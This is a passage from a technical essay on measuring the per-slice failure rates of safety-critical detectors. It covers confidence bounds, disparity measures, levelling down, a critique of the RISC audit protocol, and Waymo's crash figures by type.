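In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) provide free software that calculates confidence intervals from each group's own data. For rates, it uses the Wilson score interval, which stays wide when a small group has no errors. Many simpler formulas would give that group an interval of zero width, wrongly ruling out any failures after as few as 20 successes. Users can also set a minimum group size, and a safety team should set it low enough to keep every required slice in the report.

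### When the worst slice is only unlucky

Judging each slice by its own rate creates the opposite risk, because some slices will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 5% in each of 100 slices, with 50 cases per slice. The worst slice will typically have seven misses, or 14%, and about eight slices will have none. A manager seeing this might order an expensive repair for a slice that is no worse than the others.

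This problem affects most summaries of disparity. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the difference between the best and worst groups, and found that all six overstate the true disparity. In their simulations, dividing the same 5,000 people into more groups made the overstatement worse, because each group was smaller. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model treats people less equally by language than by age only because there are more languages than age groups.

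Lum and colleagues propose a correction for one of these summaries, the variance between groups. On average,

variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error

Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates leaves an estimate of the variance of the true rates. In the example with 100 identical slices, each measured rate has a sampling variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 50 = 0.00095. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points even though the true rates don't differ. An evaluator who skipped the correction could mistake this noise for real differences between slices.

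A confidence interval for the variance requires a further correction. Evaluators often use the bootstrap, which redraws cases at random from the test data many times and recalculates the result each time. Every redraw adds new sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so a single subtraction removes only about half of the total noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both parts and call the result the double-corrected estimator.

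They tested it on 100 simulated groups of 50 people. When all the groups had the same true performance, none of the 1,000 intervals from the uncorrected or singly corrected estimates contained the true variance of zero, while 99.7% of the double-corrected intervals did. When the groups' true performance differed, 15.4% of the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance, compared with 67.6% after one correction and 94.9% after two. On real census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that an income classifier's ability to identify high earners differed by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

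This correction helps us decide whether slices differ in general, but we can't use a variance to identify the dangerous one. If 99 slices have a miss rate of 5% and one has 30%, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. It is also 2.5 points if half the slices have a rate of 3% and half have 8%. A safety engineer would respond very differently to these two cases.

### Correcting the estimate for a selected slice

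Medical researchers have a similar problem, which they call the winner's curse, when they search a drug trial for the patients who respond most strongly. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that choosing a subgroup for its extreme result biases the estimate towards that extreme. An ordinary confidence interval ignores the search, so it will contain the true effect less often than it should.

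Recent papers offer several corrections. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) adjusts the estimate to account for researchers having chosen the subgroup because it ranked first. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) uses a resampling method from Guo and He to calculate a lower confidence bound for the largest effect. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections and recommends different ones depending on whether the main goal is to remove bias, reduce error or get reliable intervals.

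A lower bound on a detector's miss rate in its worst slice could show that the problem is real. If that bound were 10%, the developer couldn't dismiss the result as bad luck. But a lower bound can't show that a slice is safe. That takes an upper bound, and a correction that reduces the worst slice's estimate doesn't provide one.

Testing the slice again on fresh data is simpler. With another 50 cases, whichever of the 100 identical slices did worst the first time would average a 5% failure rate, while a slice with a true rate of 14% would probably do badly again.

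### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

A 95% upper bound has a 5% chance of being too low. With 100 slices, about five bounds could be too low, and these would tend to be for slices that had few misses by chance. For example, if every slice had a true miss rate of 6% and 50 cases, four or five slices would probably have no misses. Their upper bounds would be 5.8%, just below the true rate.

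The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk among the slices, so each of the 100 bounds needs 99.95% confidence. For a slice with no misses in 50 cases, this raises the upper bound from 5.8% to 14%. The bound is much looser, but a reader can look through all 100 results, pick any slice and still rely on its bound.

Many slices overlap, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. "Child at night" and "partly hidden child at night" share some of the same cases, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for this by resampling the whole test set:

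1. They calculate how far each group's performance is from a target, such as the overall miss rate.
2. They redraw the test set at random many times and calculate how much each group's result changes.
3. For each redraw, they rescale the changes to allow for group size and record the largest one across all the groups.
4. They find the value that 95% of these largest changes stay below, and use it to set the margin for every group.

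Because the margin allows for the largest error in any group, all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability when the test set is large. Small groups get wider margins. In an early version of the method, those margins were so wide that the bounds were useless for most groups, so Cherian and Candès changed the scaling.

In one simulation with 400 cases, the new version's bounds were tight enough to confirm 43% of the groups that truly met a chosen standard, up from 15% with the old scaling. With 1,600 cases, it confirmed 74%. But the guarantee was only approximate in smaller tests. With 100 to 400 cases, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time.

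Failure rates for very rare slices remain difficult to estimate. Cherian and Candès usually apply the improved scaling only to groups with at least 1% of the data. For a slice with 0.1% of the data, the margin is about 32 times as wide as the improved scaling would make it. A safety team with a fixed list of small slices may do better by using exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction, or by staging more scenes.

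Cherian and Candès also distinguish certifying a group (declaring its performance acceptable) from flagging it as a possible problem. They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but limit only the expected share of flags that are false, for example to 10%. They used flags on a risk-scoring system for defendants in the United States. Among 6,781 people, nearly every group under 25 had a false positive rate significantly more than five points above the average.

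This distinction suits safety well because a false certificate could put a car that can't detect children on the road, while a false flag only requires some extra testing.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use one test for large groups and a Bayesian test for small ones. They also calculate which group sizes are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant, and call this range the "no-power" zone. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, for example, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to find a significant disadvantage, even if all of them are rejected.

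Marking the no-power zone helps evaluators see which results are uninformative. But the procedure assumes there is no disparity unless there is evidence of one. For a hazard slice, the developer should have to assume the miss rate is too high and provide evidence that it isn't. A slice with twenty cases would then remain uncleared instead of appearing free of problems.

Sutariya and Petersen also correct for the number of groups, with a variant of the Bonferroni correction. They warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Their software compares each group with people who differ from it in every attribute, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. For a detector, this would mean comparing children at night with adults by day. Any difference could come from age, darkness or the combination, so an engineer would need further comparisons to find the cause.

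### When borrowing data is defensible

A safety team can reasonably use data borrowed from similar slices to decide which slices to test next. If a slice has only five cases, its own failure rate is almost useless for that decision, but the borrowed data may give the team a reason to test it further. A mistake at this stage wastes some testing or delays the discovery of a problem, but the team has not yet declared the slice safe.

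Even for ranking, the team shouldn't use shrunk estimates alone. With the same settings as before, a slice with 65 misses in 500 cases has a shrunk estimate of 12.2%. Children, with 6 misses in 20 cases, have a shrunk estimate of 11.9% and would rank second, even though the detector missed them at more than twice the rate. The team can avoid this by also ranking the slices by their own upper bounds and testing those near the top of either list.

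A shrunk estimate is not enough to clear a slice, because other slices' results can pull it below the limit. The evidence should come from the slice's own cases, preferably new ones, with bounds that hold for all the slices the developer wants to clear. If the team staged another 200 scenes with children, 24 misses would suggest that the estimate of 12% was about right, while 60 would favor the original 30%. The original 20 cases are too few to show which estimate is right, and scenes with adults in daylight could not show it, however many the team added.

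These tests are still needed when unlabelled data are available. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that fills in missing outcomes using patterns in the labelled cases. This could help a carmaker with thousands of hours of unlabelled video. But if only 20 labelled cases show children stepping out from behind parked cars, the filled-in outcomes for similar scenes may depend heavily on labelled cases of other kinds of pedestrian.

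Data borrowed from a related slice can be a reason to doubt good results in a small one. If a detector misses many partly hidden adults, 20 successes with partly hidden children are weak evidence that it detects them reliably. The team should test it on more partly hidden children before relying on those results.

Engineers sometimes have a good physical reason to expect two slices to have similar failure rates. For example, if a camera system is symmetrical, they may expect it to handle pedestrians crossing from the left and from the right equally well. In such cases, they can merge the slices before the test and explain why in the report. A reviewer can challenge that decision more easily than a choice of λ, and can ask for the separate counts to check it.

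## Equal performance across slices against a minimum standard for each

Once a developer has a miss rate and an upper bound for every slice, someone has to decide whether those figures are good enough. Fairness evaluators usually compare the groups with each other and look for parity, meaning equal performance. Safety engineers compare each slice with a minimum standard that it must meet however the other slices perform. The same detector can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

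### Differences, ratios and the "high nineties"

The miss rates of 0.01 and 0.1 in the example from Barocas and colleagues differ tenfold, but the disparity looks much smaller when the report gives detection rates of 99% and 90% instead. They cite a warning from NIST that readers become indifferent to differences between accuracies in the "high nineties", which is a good reason to report errors. If a face recognition system at an office door goes from accepting 99% of employees to accepting 98%, it locks out twice as many people, even though the change in accuracy sounds trivial.

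A disparity can also seem to shrink when measured as a difference but grow when measured as a ratio. If an update cuts a detector's miss rate from 10% to 2% by day and from 20% to 6% at night, the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 4, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. The ratio of the detection rates, day to night, falls from 1.13 to 1.04. WHO's *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* describes the same conflict between absolute and relative measures in health statistics. The developer could say that the disparity had shrunk and a critic could say that it had grown, and both would be right. None of these measures shows that the detector now misses far fewer people in both slices.

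### Summarising a table with many groups

Reports with more than two groups need other summaries. ISO/IEC (2024), in an international standard numbered 19795-10, lists two for biometric systems such as face recognition. One divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (for four groups, the fourth root of their product). The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In the version that Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, adapted for error rates, it works out as

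Gini coefficient = average difference between two groups / (2 × average rate)

It is 0 when all the groups have the same rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. NIST publishes both measures for face recognition algorithms, along with several others, including the ratio of the worst rate to the best.

This table applies five measures to two invented pedestrian detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
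|---|---:|---:|
| Miss rate, adults by day | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| Miss rate, adults at night | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Miss rate, children by day | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Miss rate, children at night | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| Worst minus best | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Worst / best | 8.0 | 1.05 |
| Worst / arithmetic mean | 2.13 | 1.02 |
| Worst / geometric mean | 2.83 | 1.02 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Detector B scores better on all five measures, although the miss rate in its best slice is more than 12 times the rate in A's worst. If the minimum standard were a miss rate of 1% or less, A would pass in every slice and B in none. Like B, the real detectors that Li and colleagues tested could have high miss rates across groups. After dark, they missed nearly half of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

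NIST discussed this problem in NISTIR 8429, a 2022 report on how to summarise differences between demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST considered in the draft how to avoid making an algorithm with very low error rates look worse than one that is less accurate for everyone. NIST found no measure that suited its results perfectly, and its leading candidate was the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. In the table above, detector B still scores better on that measure, so readers also need the underlying rates. NIST's current tables include the best and worst rates.

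The company Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for Black and white people of each sex. In NIST's results from July 2022, however, the false match rate for its worst group was 20.63 times the geometric mean, presumably because NIST compared more groups. A customer can't tell from either claim how often the algorithm falsely matches people in that group. The rate would be about one in 48,000 if the geometric mean were one in a million, but about one in 485 if the geometric mean were one in 10,000.

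### Measures that break down in use

Howard and colleagues tested two earlier proposals on NIST's results for 126 algorithms and eight demographic groups. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, is 1 minus a weighted sum of the largest difference between groups in false match rate and the largest difference in missed match rate. False match rates are so small that, with equal weights, they barely affected the score. More than 95% of the scores fell between 0.9 and 1, which creates the same problem as scores in the high nineties.

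The Inequity Rate, from scientists at NIST, weights the ratios of the worst error rates to the best and multiplies them together. It is undefined if one group has no errors, because the calculation would divide by zero. In a safety report, a perfect result in one slice would therefore leave the developer without a score.

The Gini coefficient avoids both problems, but it measures only inequality. Howard and colleagues point out that a face recognition system that never matches any two photographs treats every group equally. A pedestrian detector that never detects anyone would also perform equally across groups.

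Howard and colleagues therefore recommend considering accuracy and equality together. They discard any algorithm that another one beats on both, which leaves nine of the 126. The most accurate of these failed to match about 0.22% of genuine pairs and had an inequality score of 0.54. Another failed on about 0.38% but had a better inequality score of 0.37. They leave the choice between them to the system's designers. But the designers can't tell from these figures whether the more equal algorithm makes fewer errors for the worst-off group or only more errors for everyone else.

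ISO/IEC does not set an acceptable amount of disparity either, leaving that to regulators or procurement guidelines. But it requires testers to state in advance how large a difference they are interested in, which makes it harder to choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results. A limit on disparity would not limit errors, though, so Detector B would pass a rule that no two groups may differ by more than one percentage point.

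### Working back from a tolerable rate of harm

To set a minimum standard, engineers can start from the amount of harm that people are prepared to tolerate. Solving the expected-harm formula for the failure rate gives a limit for each slice:

highest acceptable miss rate = tolerable serious injuries per million km / (dangerous encounters per million km × chance that a miss causes a serious injury)

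A dangerous encounter is one in which the car will hit the pedestrian unless someone or something reacts. In an invented example, a regulator tolerates 0.01 serious injuries per million kilometres in each slice. The car has 50 dangerous encounters with adults at night over that distance. A miss causes a serious injury in 20% of them, because the driver or pedestrian often reacts in time. The limit for this slice is therefore

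0.01 / (50 × 0.2) = 0.1%

For children who step out from behind parked cars, the car has only 0.5 dangerous encounters per million kilometres, but a miss causes a serious injury in 80% of them. The same formula gives

0.01 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5%

The limit for children is perversely 25 times looser because encounters with them are rare, even though missing a child is four times as likely to cause a serious injury. Integrity levels have a similar weakness, since low exposure can lower the level assigned to a very severe hazard.

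The regulator can avoid this by limiting the risk in each encounter:

highest acceptable miss rate = tolerable risk per encounter / chance that a miss causes a serious injury

If the tolerable risk is one serious injury in 5,000 encounters, the limit stays at 0.1% for adults at night but becomes 0.025% for children. The limit no longer depends on exposure, and it is stricter where a miss is more dangerous. It would be sensible to calculate both this limit and the exposure-based one and apply the lower, because a very common situation can injure many people even when each encounter carries little risk.

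No formula can determine how much risk is tolerable. If the benchmark is human driving, a car could meet it and still be dangerous at night, because humans also drive less safely in the dark. The standard also needs a separate limit on false alarms, because otherwise a developer could meet it with a car that brakes for everything.

### When slower driving or another sensor compensates

Showing that a system meets a strict limit takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for children is below 0.025%, a tester would need about 12,000 independent scenes without a single miss, which is more than most developers could stage.

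The car can also become safer without a better detector. Suppose it slows from 50 to 30 km/h when passing parked vehicles, and this reduces the chance that a miss causes a serious injury from 80% to 10%. The highest acceptable miss rate rises from 0.025% to 0.2%, and the number of scenes needed falls to about 1,500. These figures are invented, and a real safety case would need evidence of how much slowing down helps.

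Night-time detection need not match daytime detection. If a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 0.5% at night, but the car drives slowly enough at night to make each miss a fifth as likely to cause a serious injury, pedestrians face the same risk of serious injury per encounter. The developer should state the night-time speed that the result assumes, because a car that fails to slow down after dark no longer meets the standard.

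A second sensor can compensate too. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians at night and a thermal sensor misses 10%, they will both miss the same person 0.1% of the time, provided their failures are independent. But if the thermal sensor misses half of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is 0.5%, five times the limit for adults at night. The tester therefore has to measure how often both sensors miss the same person in that slice, rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

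In some conditions, neither slower driving nor another sensor will be enough to meet the minimum standard. The developer should then remove those conditions from the car's operating domain, however well the car performs elsewhere.

### Levelling down

A developer can also achieve parity by making a system worse. For example, a detector might miss 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If the developer discards daytime detections until the detector also misses 10% by day, the disparity disappears, but performance at night is no better. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians in each slice, total misses rise from 120 to 200.

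This is an example of "levelling down", which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness measures achieve equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. They trace this to "strict egalitarianism by default". Researchers who can measure fairness only by how performance is distributed between groups can correct only that distribution. This works against what Mittelstadt and his co-authors see as the field's purpose, improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups.

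"The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning" finds that researchers do not currently do the measurement, reporting or analysis that could justify levelling down in practice, and it proposes a framework based on harms instead. A minimum rate for each group fits that approach well. If night-time detection falls short, the developer has to improve it, because making daytime detection worse does not help the system pass.

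Levelling down is easier to defend when people compete for something. If a hiring tool gives one group an undeserved advantage, removing the advantage makes that group worse off but improves the other applicants' chances. Pedestrians don't compete this way, because braking for an adult at noon doesn't make a child at midnight less safe.

Some fairness researchers judge a model by its worst-performing group, which also removes the incentive to equalize results by making the better-performing groups worse. But this only ranks models against each other. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in its worst slice ranks above one that misses 12%, even if both are too unsafe to use on the road.

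### Why the best possible model can be unequal

Levelling down is a bad way to achieve parity, and Pfohl and colleagues question whether parity is a reliable sign of fairness. Their NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, uses causal diagrams and simulations to determine when disparities remain even in a model that predicts as well as the available information allows.

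One of their simulations has two groups of people, a single measurement x for each person, and a yes-or-no outcome. We can think of x as a blood test result and the outcome as a disease. The chance of having the disease depends on the test result in the same way for everyone:

chance of disease = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × x))

The groups differ only in their test results, which average −2 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs differ between groups but relate to the outcome in the same way.

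The best possible model uses this exact formula. If it predicts disease whenever the chance is at least 50%, it does so for everyone whose test result is zero or higher. The simulation's settings imply roughly these results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the disease | 28% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 96% | 40% |

Knowing someone's group would not improve the predictions, and no other model could be more accurate with this test. Yet an evaluator checking for parity would find a bias against group 2 in the accuracy figures and against group 1 in the miss rates.

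To check whether the test results explain a disparity, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that its test results have the same distribution as those of one group. They then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its actual performance in that group. In this simulation the two should match, because people with the same test result have the same chance of disease in either group. If a difference remained, something other than the test results would have to explain it.

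The right variable to control for depends on what causes what. A blood test may measure a cause of a disease, whereas a pedestrian's presence causes the image that a detector processes. If darkness changes how people appear in the image, this resembles what Pfohl and colleagues call presentation shift, under which even the best possible model does not generally have equal miss rates across groups. A camera-based detector is therefore likely to miss more people at night, even after excellent training.

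They also applied the method to census data from California. People's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted high incomes than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. The method can thus distinguish disparities that look similar in an ordinary table, but it can't establish which are acceptable.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge the serious limitation that a controlled comparison may not detect a bad model. A model that uses only the blood test treats people with the same result alike, however poor its predictions are, so under covariate shift the comparison would find no unexplained disparity. This limitation matters even more for safety. Poor lighting might fully explain why a detector misses more road workers than office workers, but the road workers would still be in danger. The explanation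 could help engineers choose a repair, but it wouldn't make the miss rate acceptable.

### When failures are missing from the test data

The blood test example assumes that the data represent everyone. Pfohl and colleagues also simulate selection bias, where some people are less likely than others to enter the data. In one version, the data include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but only 50% of the sick people in one group and 25% in the other.

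Suppose some people in each group have a true disease risk of 50%, but among those who enter the data, only 38% in the first group and 24% in the second have the disease. A model that fits each group's data perfectly would predict these percentages, and it would seem perfectly calibrated on test data with the same gaps, because the percentages would be correct there. But in the full population, it would underestimate these people's risk in both groups, and by more in the second.

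An evaluator can't discover this by comparing groups within the data. Pfohl and colleagues argue that evaluators must make explicit assumptions about how people came to be in the data. If inclusion depends on both the outcome and the group, as it does here, even the best model for the selected data can be wrong by different amounts for different groups.

A minimum standard doesn't protect against this problem. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians photographed at night. If the annotators also overlook 100 of those 200 because the pictures are so dark, the test set contains 900 pedestrians and 100 misses. The measured miss rate is 11% instead of 20%, so the detector could pass a 15% standard that it should fail. Staged scenes avoid this error because the tester knows where every person is standing.

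### Unequal risk when every slice passes

Disparities are still worth measuring, even though the case against parity as a test of safety is strong. Suppose the maximum allowed miss rate is 0.1%, and a detector misses 0.01% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 0.09% of darker-skinned ones. The detector meets the standard for both groups, but all else being equal, darker-skinned pedestrians face nine times the risk. They did not choose that risk, and many of them may never benefit from the car.

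A gap like this may also point to an affordable improvement. The same hardware already does much better for one group under the same conditions, so more varied training data might help the other. But darker skin reflects less light, which could account for part of the gap. The developer would have to investigate the cause, and would have no reason to if the report showed only that both groups had passed.

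Road workers raise a different problem because they meet danger more often. At the limit of one serious injury per 5,000 dangerous encounters, someone with one such encounter a year has a 0.02% annual risk, while a road worker with 50 a year has a risk of about 1%. The car meets the per-encounter standard in both cases, but most people would probably consider the worker's annual risk far too high. A regulator could also limit the annual risk to the most exposed people, which would require a lower miss rate for people in work clothes.

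In a 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended redressing inequalities in vulnerability among road users. Equal miss rates would leave children less safe than adults in the parked-car example, because a child whom the car misses is more likely to be seriously injured. The limit per encounter already requires better detection of children. A car that exactly meets the limits of 0.1% for adults at night and 0.025% for children gives both the same risk of serious injury in each dangerous encounter.

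Reducing these inequalities does not require sorting people into groups on the road. ISO/IEC uses the term "differential treatment" for systems that treat people differently by demographic group, such as one that uses separate models for male and female faces. A car that slowed down only for children would have to recognise them first, so it would fail to protect any it missed. Slowing down near schools and beside parked cars protects children without classifying anyone.

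Requiring parity before release could still do harm. Suppose an update reduces the miss rate from 0.01% to 0.002% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and from 0.09% to 0.08% for darker-skinned ones. The ratio between the two rates rises from 9 to 40, but blocking the update would leave both groups at greater risk. The developer should release it, publish both rates, and explain why darker-skinned pedestrians gained so little.

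## Safety reports that already break results down by hazard

A minimum standard for each slice protects people only if there is enough evidence that the system meets it, so a safety report has to state how much evidence there is. RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage), a test protocol for self-driving systems published in 2026, includes the amount of evidence in its results. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, instead reports the number of crashes its cars have had, by crash type and severity. Together, the two supply most of the fields a report would need for an engineer to judge a pedestrian detector.

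### How RISC chooses its slices

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD first asked the language model GPT-5.5 for 15 to 25 hazard slices that matter to a camera-based pedestrian detector in German cities at up to 60 km/h. For each slice, Hüger requested a definition, the reasons for the risk and a simple way to find matching images. Hüger then reviewed the list by hand and kept six: night, pedestrians near or behind vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, blur, glare and dense crowds.

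A language model seems well suited to this step, because most hazards are common knowledge and the risk is that a team forgets one. It is less likely to suggest an unexpected hazard, such as reflective strips.

The pruning of slices is more worrying because it can exclude deadly hazards that are hard to tag. The prompt allowed only slices that software could find with simple signals, and Hüger dropped a suggested slice for crosswalks because no available signal identified it reliably. None of the final six slices covers children or rain.

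Each remaining slice gets a weight, which is proportional to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Hüger describes detectability as how difficult the condition is for the detector, but dividing by it makes sense only if a higher value means the condition is easier. With that reading, the formula is close to expected harm, with a guess about detectability in place of a measured failure rate. A guess is reasonable because the weights are used only to choose what to test.

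Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. For example, a driver who has seen the car brake reliably all summer may stop watching the road on dark evenings. Overreliance has an effect similar to that of controllability in ISO 26262, because an inattentive driver is less able to prevent a collision.

Hüger publishes the weights but not the ratings behind them, so readers can't check the multiplication. An image's score is the sum of the weights of all its slices, so an image with a small pedestrian, a crowd and someone near a vehicle scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23, or 0.46. The sum doesn't include any extra danger when conditions occur together. RISC then selects the images with the highest scores for a detailed audit.

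### The test on 1,000 images

Hüger tried the protocol on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection recorded from cars. The detector was YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a widely used model. RISC selected 200 images, and Hüger compared them with 200 random ones and 200 that simple hand-written rules had picked. These are the numbers of images in each slice, converted from the published percentages:

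| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 images | Random 200 | Hand-written rules, 200 | RISC, 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near or behind a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 24 | 122 |
| Night | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 46 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 23 | 21 |

The main result is the critical failure discovery rate, which was 34.0% for the random images, 35.0% for the hand-written rules and 98.5% for RISC. Hüger concludes that the protocol makes a fixed audit budget more informative.

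Most of this increase comes from how the measure is defined. An image counts as a critical failure only if the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it and the image belongs to at least one of the six slices. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belong to no slice, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 73 that could count. This limits the sample's expected score to about 37%, however often the detector fails. All of RISC's 200 images were in a slice, so its score could reach 100%.

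The random sample scored 34.0%, or 68 images, but only roughly 73 of its images could count, and about 93% of those did. Choosing 200 images at random from the 366 that belong to a slice would therefore also have scored about 93%, without any weights. Restricting the choice to those images accounts for about 59 of the 64.5 points gained, which leaves at most five or six for the weights.

A second measure, which multiplies each critical failure by the image's risk score, was 7.56% for the random images and 27.81% for RISC's. But RISC had selected its images for their high risk scores. Given the weights and slice counts, the random images could have scored at most about 7.7%, and RISC's about 28.2%. Both sets reached 98.6% of their maximum, so on this measure RISC was no better than random selection at predicting where the detector would fail.

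The detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random images, so there was little to predict. An audit method would be more useful for a detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand, because a random sample might contain no failures. This test can't show whether RISC would find such rare failures.

The number of missed pedestrians is a fairer measure of how much an auditor finds for the effort. RISC's 166 images with small pedestrians contained 1,912 misses, or 11.5 per image, compared with 9.0 per image in the set from the hand-written rules. This gain is proportionally much smaller than the increase from 35.0% to 98.5%.

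### What the detector's own tags leave out

The miss rate was 87.3% in RISC's images, lower than in the random ones. Hüger calls the RISC set "substantially harder" but explains that it contained more images in which the detector had found at least one person, so the lower miss rate does not mean that the detector handled hazards better.

The reason is that Hüger used the detector's own output to tag images as containing small pedestrians, crowds or people near vehicles. An image in which the detector found nobody could not enter any of these three slices, and it scored zero unless it was also dark, blurred or full of glare. An image with a score of zero would go to the bottom of the list even if it showed a child behind a parked van whom the detector had missed. Hüger acknowledges that the tags can share the detector's failures. Some of the tags could have come from the dataset's own labels,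 which Hüger used to score the detector.

Hüger describes the results as "audit-yield diagnostics", meaning that they measure how many failures an audit finds and do not estimate how reliable the detector is. Hüger also calls the pedestrian test an example, not a benchmark, and says RISC cannot replace a safety case. For future work, Hüger suggests a quota for each slice, a random sample as a control, and tests of whether misses change how the car drives.

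### Rare in the data or rare on the road

A quota would have helped with glare. Hüger explains that glare and blur received lower weights because they appeared less often in the 1,000 images. But Hüger defines exposure by how plausible a condition is in the operating domain, and the number of low-sun images in a dataset doesn't affect how common low sun is on the road.

The explanation doesn't match the table either. Night is rarer than glare in the images but has a higher weight, and blur is almost four times as common as crowds but has a lower weight. The number of blurred images also can't measure how common blur is in driving, because Hüger defined blur as the least sharp 10% of the images, so 100 images would have counted as blurred even if all of them were perfectly sharp.

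Because of the low weight, RISC selected none of the three glare images, though the simple hand-written rules found them all. The last places in the RISC set went to images whose only hazard was a small pedestrian, which scored 0.15, and the glare images scored less than that. With a weight of 0.16, all three would have been in the audit.

Weighting conditions by how often they appear in the data gives the lowest priority to those with the least evidence. A developer who used the audit to decide where to collect more images could repeat the gap in the next test set. Exposure figures should come from traffic counts, weather records or recorded driving, and the report should name the source.

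### Reporting thin evidence as thin

RISC's best idea is its rule that developers must report a slice even when it has too few images. They publish the measured result with a coverage statement, which describes how much test evidence supports it and warns readers not to rely on a good result from a handful of cases.

Hüger does not fully follow the rule. The paper lists night and glare as undercovered but omits both from its table of results by slice. There was nothing to report for glare, but the audit included two night images, and the rule required their result to appear with a warning.

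The rule also doesn't define "undercovered". Hüger reports each slice's share of the images, but as with New York's 2% cut-off, the number of cases matters more. A better test would call a slice undercovered if, even with no misses, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate would exceed the highest acceptable rate. At 95% confidence, a slice with a highest acceptable miss rate of 1% needs at least 299 cases. Two night images without a miss would give an upper bound of about 78%, so they could not show that the detector meets any useful standard.

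The sample-size requirement applies only to passing, since a small sample can be enough to show that a detector fails. If it misses 40 of 50 children, we can conclude that its miss rate is above 1% without testing another 249 scenes.

### Waymo's crashes by type and severity

Waymo reports crashes on public roads, so its figures include the effects of driving speed, backup sensors and everything else that can compensate for a missed detection. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, weighting the human rates towards the areas where its cars drive most.

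Waymo reports an 82% reduction in crashes that injured anyone and a 95% reduction in crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These are the results by type for crashes with any injury:

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
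| Front of one vehicle hits rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for the other common types. They account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would account for only about a sixth with human drivers. An engineer looking for the next improvement would start with these crashes, but couldn't identify them from the overall figure of 82%.

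The nine types add up to 167 Waymo crashes, while the overall rate implies about 182. The other 15 or so are presumably of types the table omits. These may include head-on crashes, because Waymo's separate table of crashes in which an airbag deployed lists nine head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected. That reduction was not statistically significant.

The method has been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The hub's latest figures use the same approach but come from Waymo itself, which publishes the underlying counts and mileage so that others can recalculate the figures.

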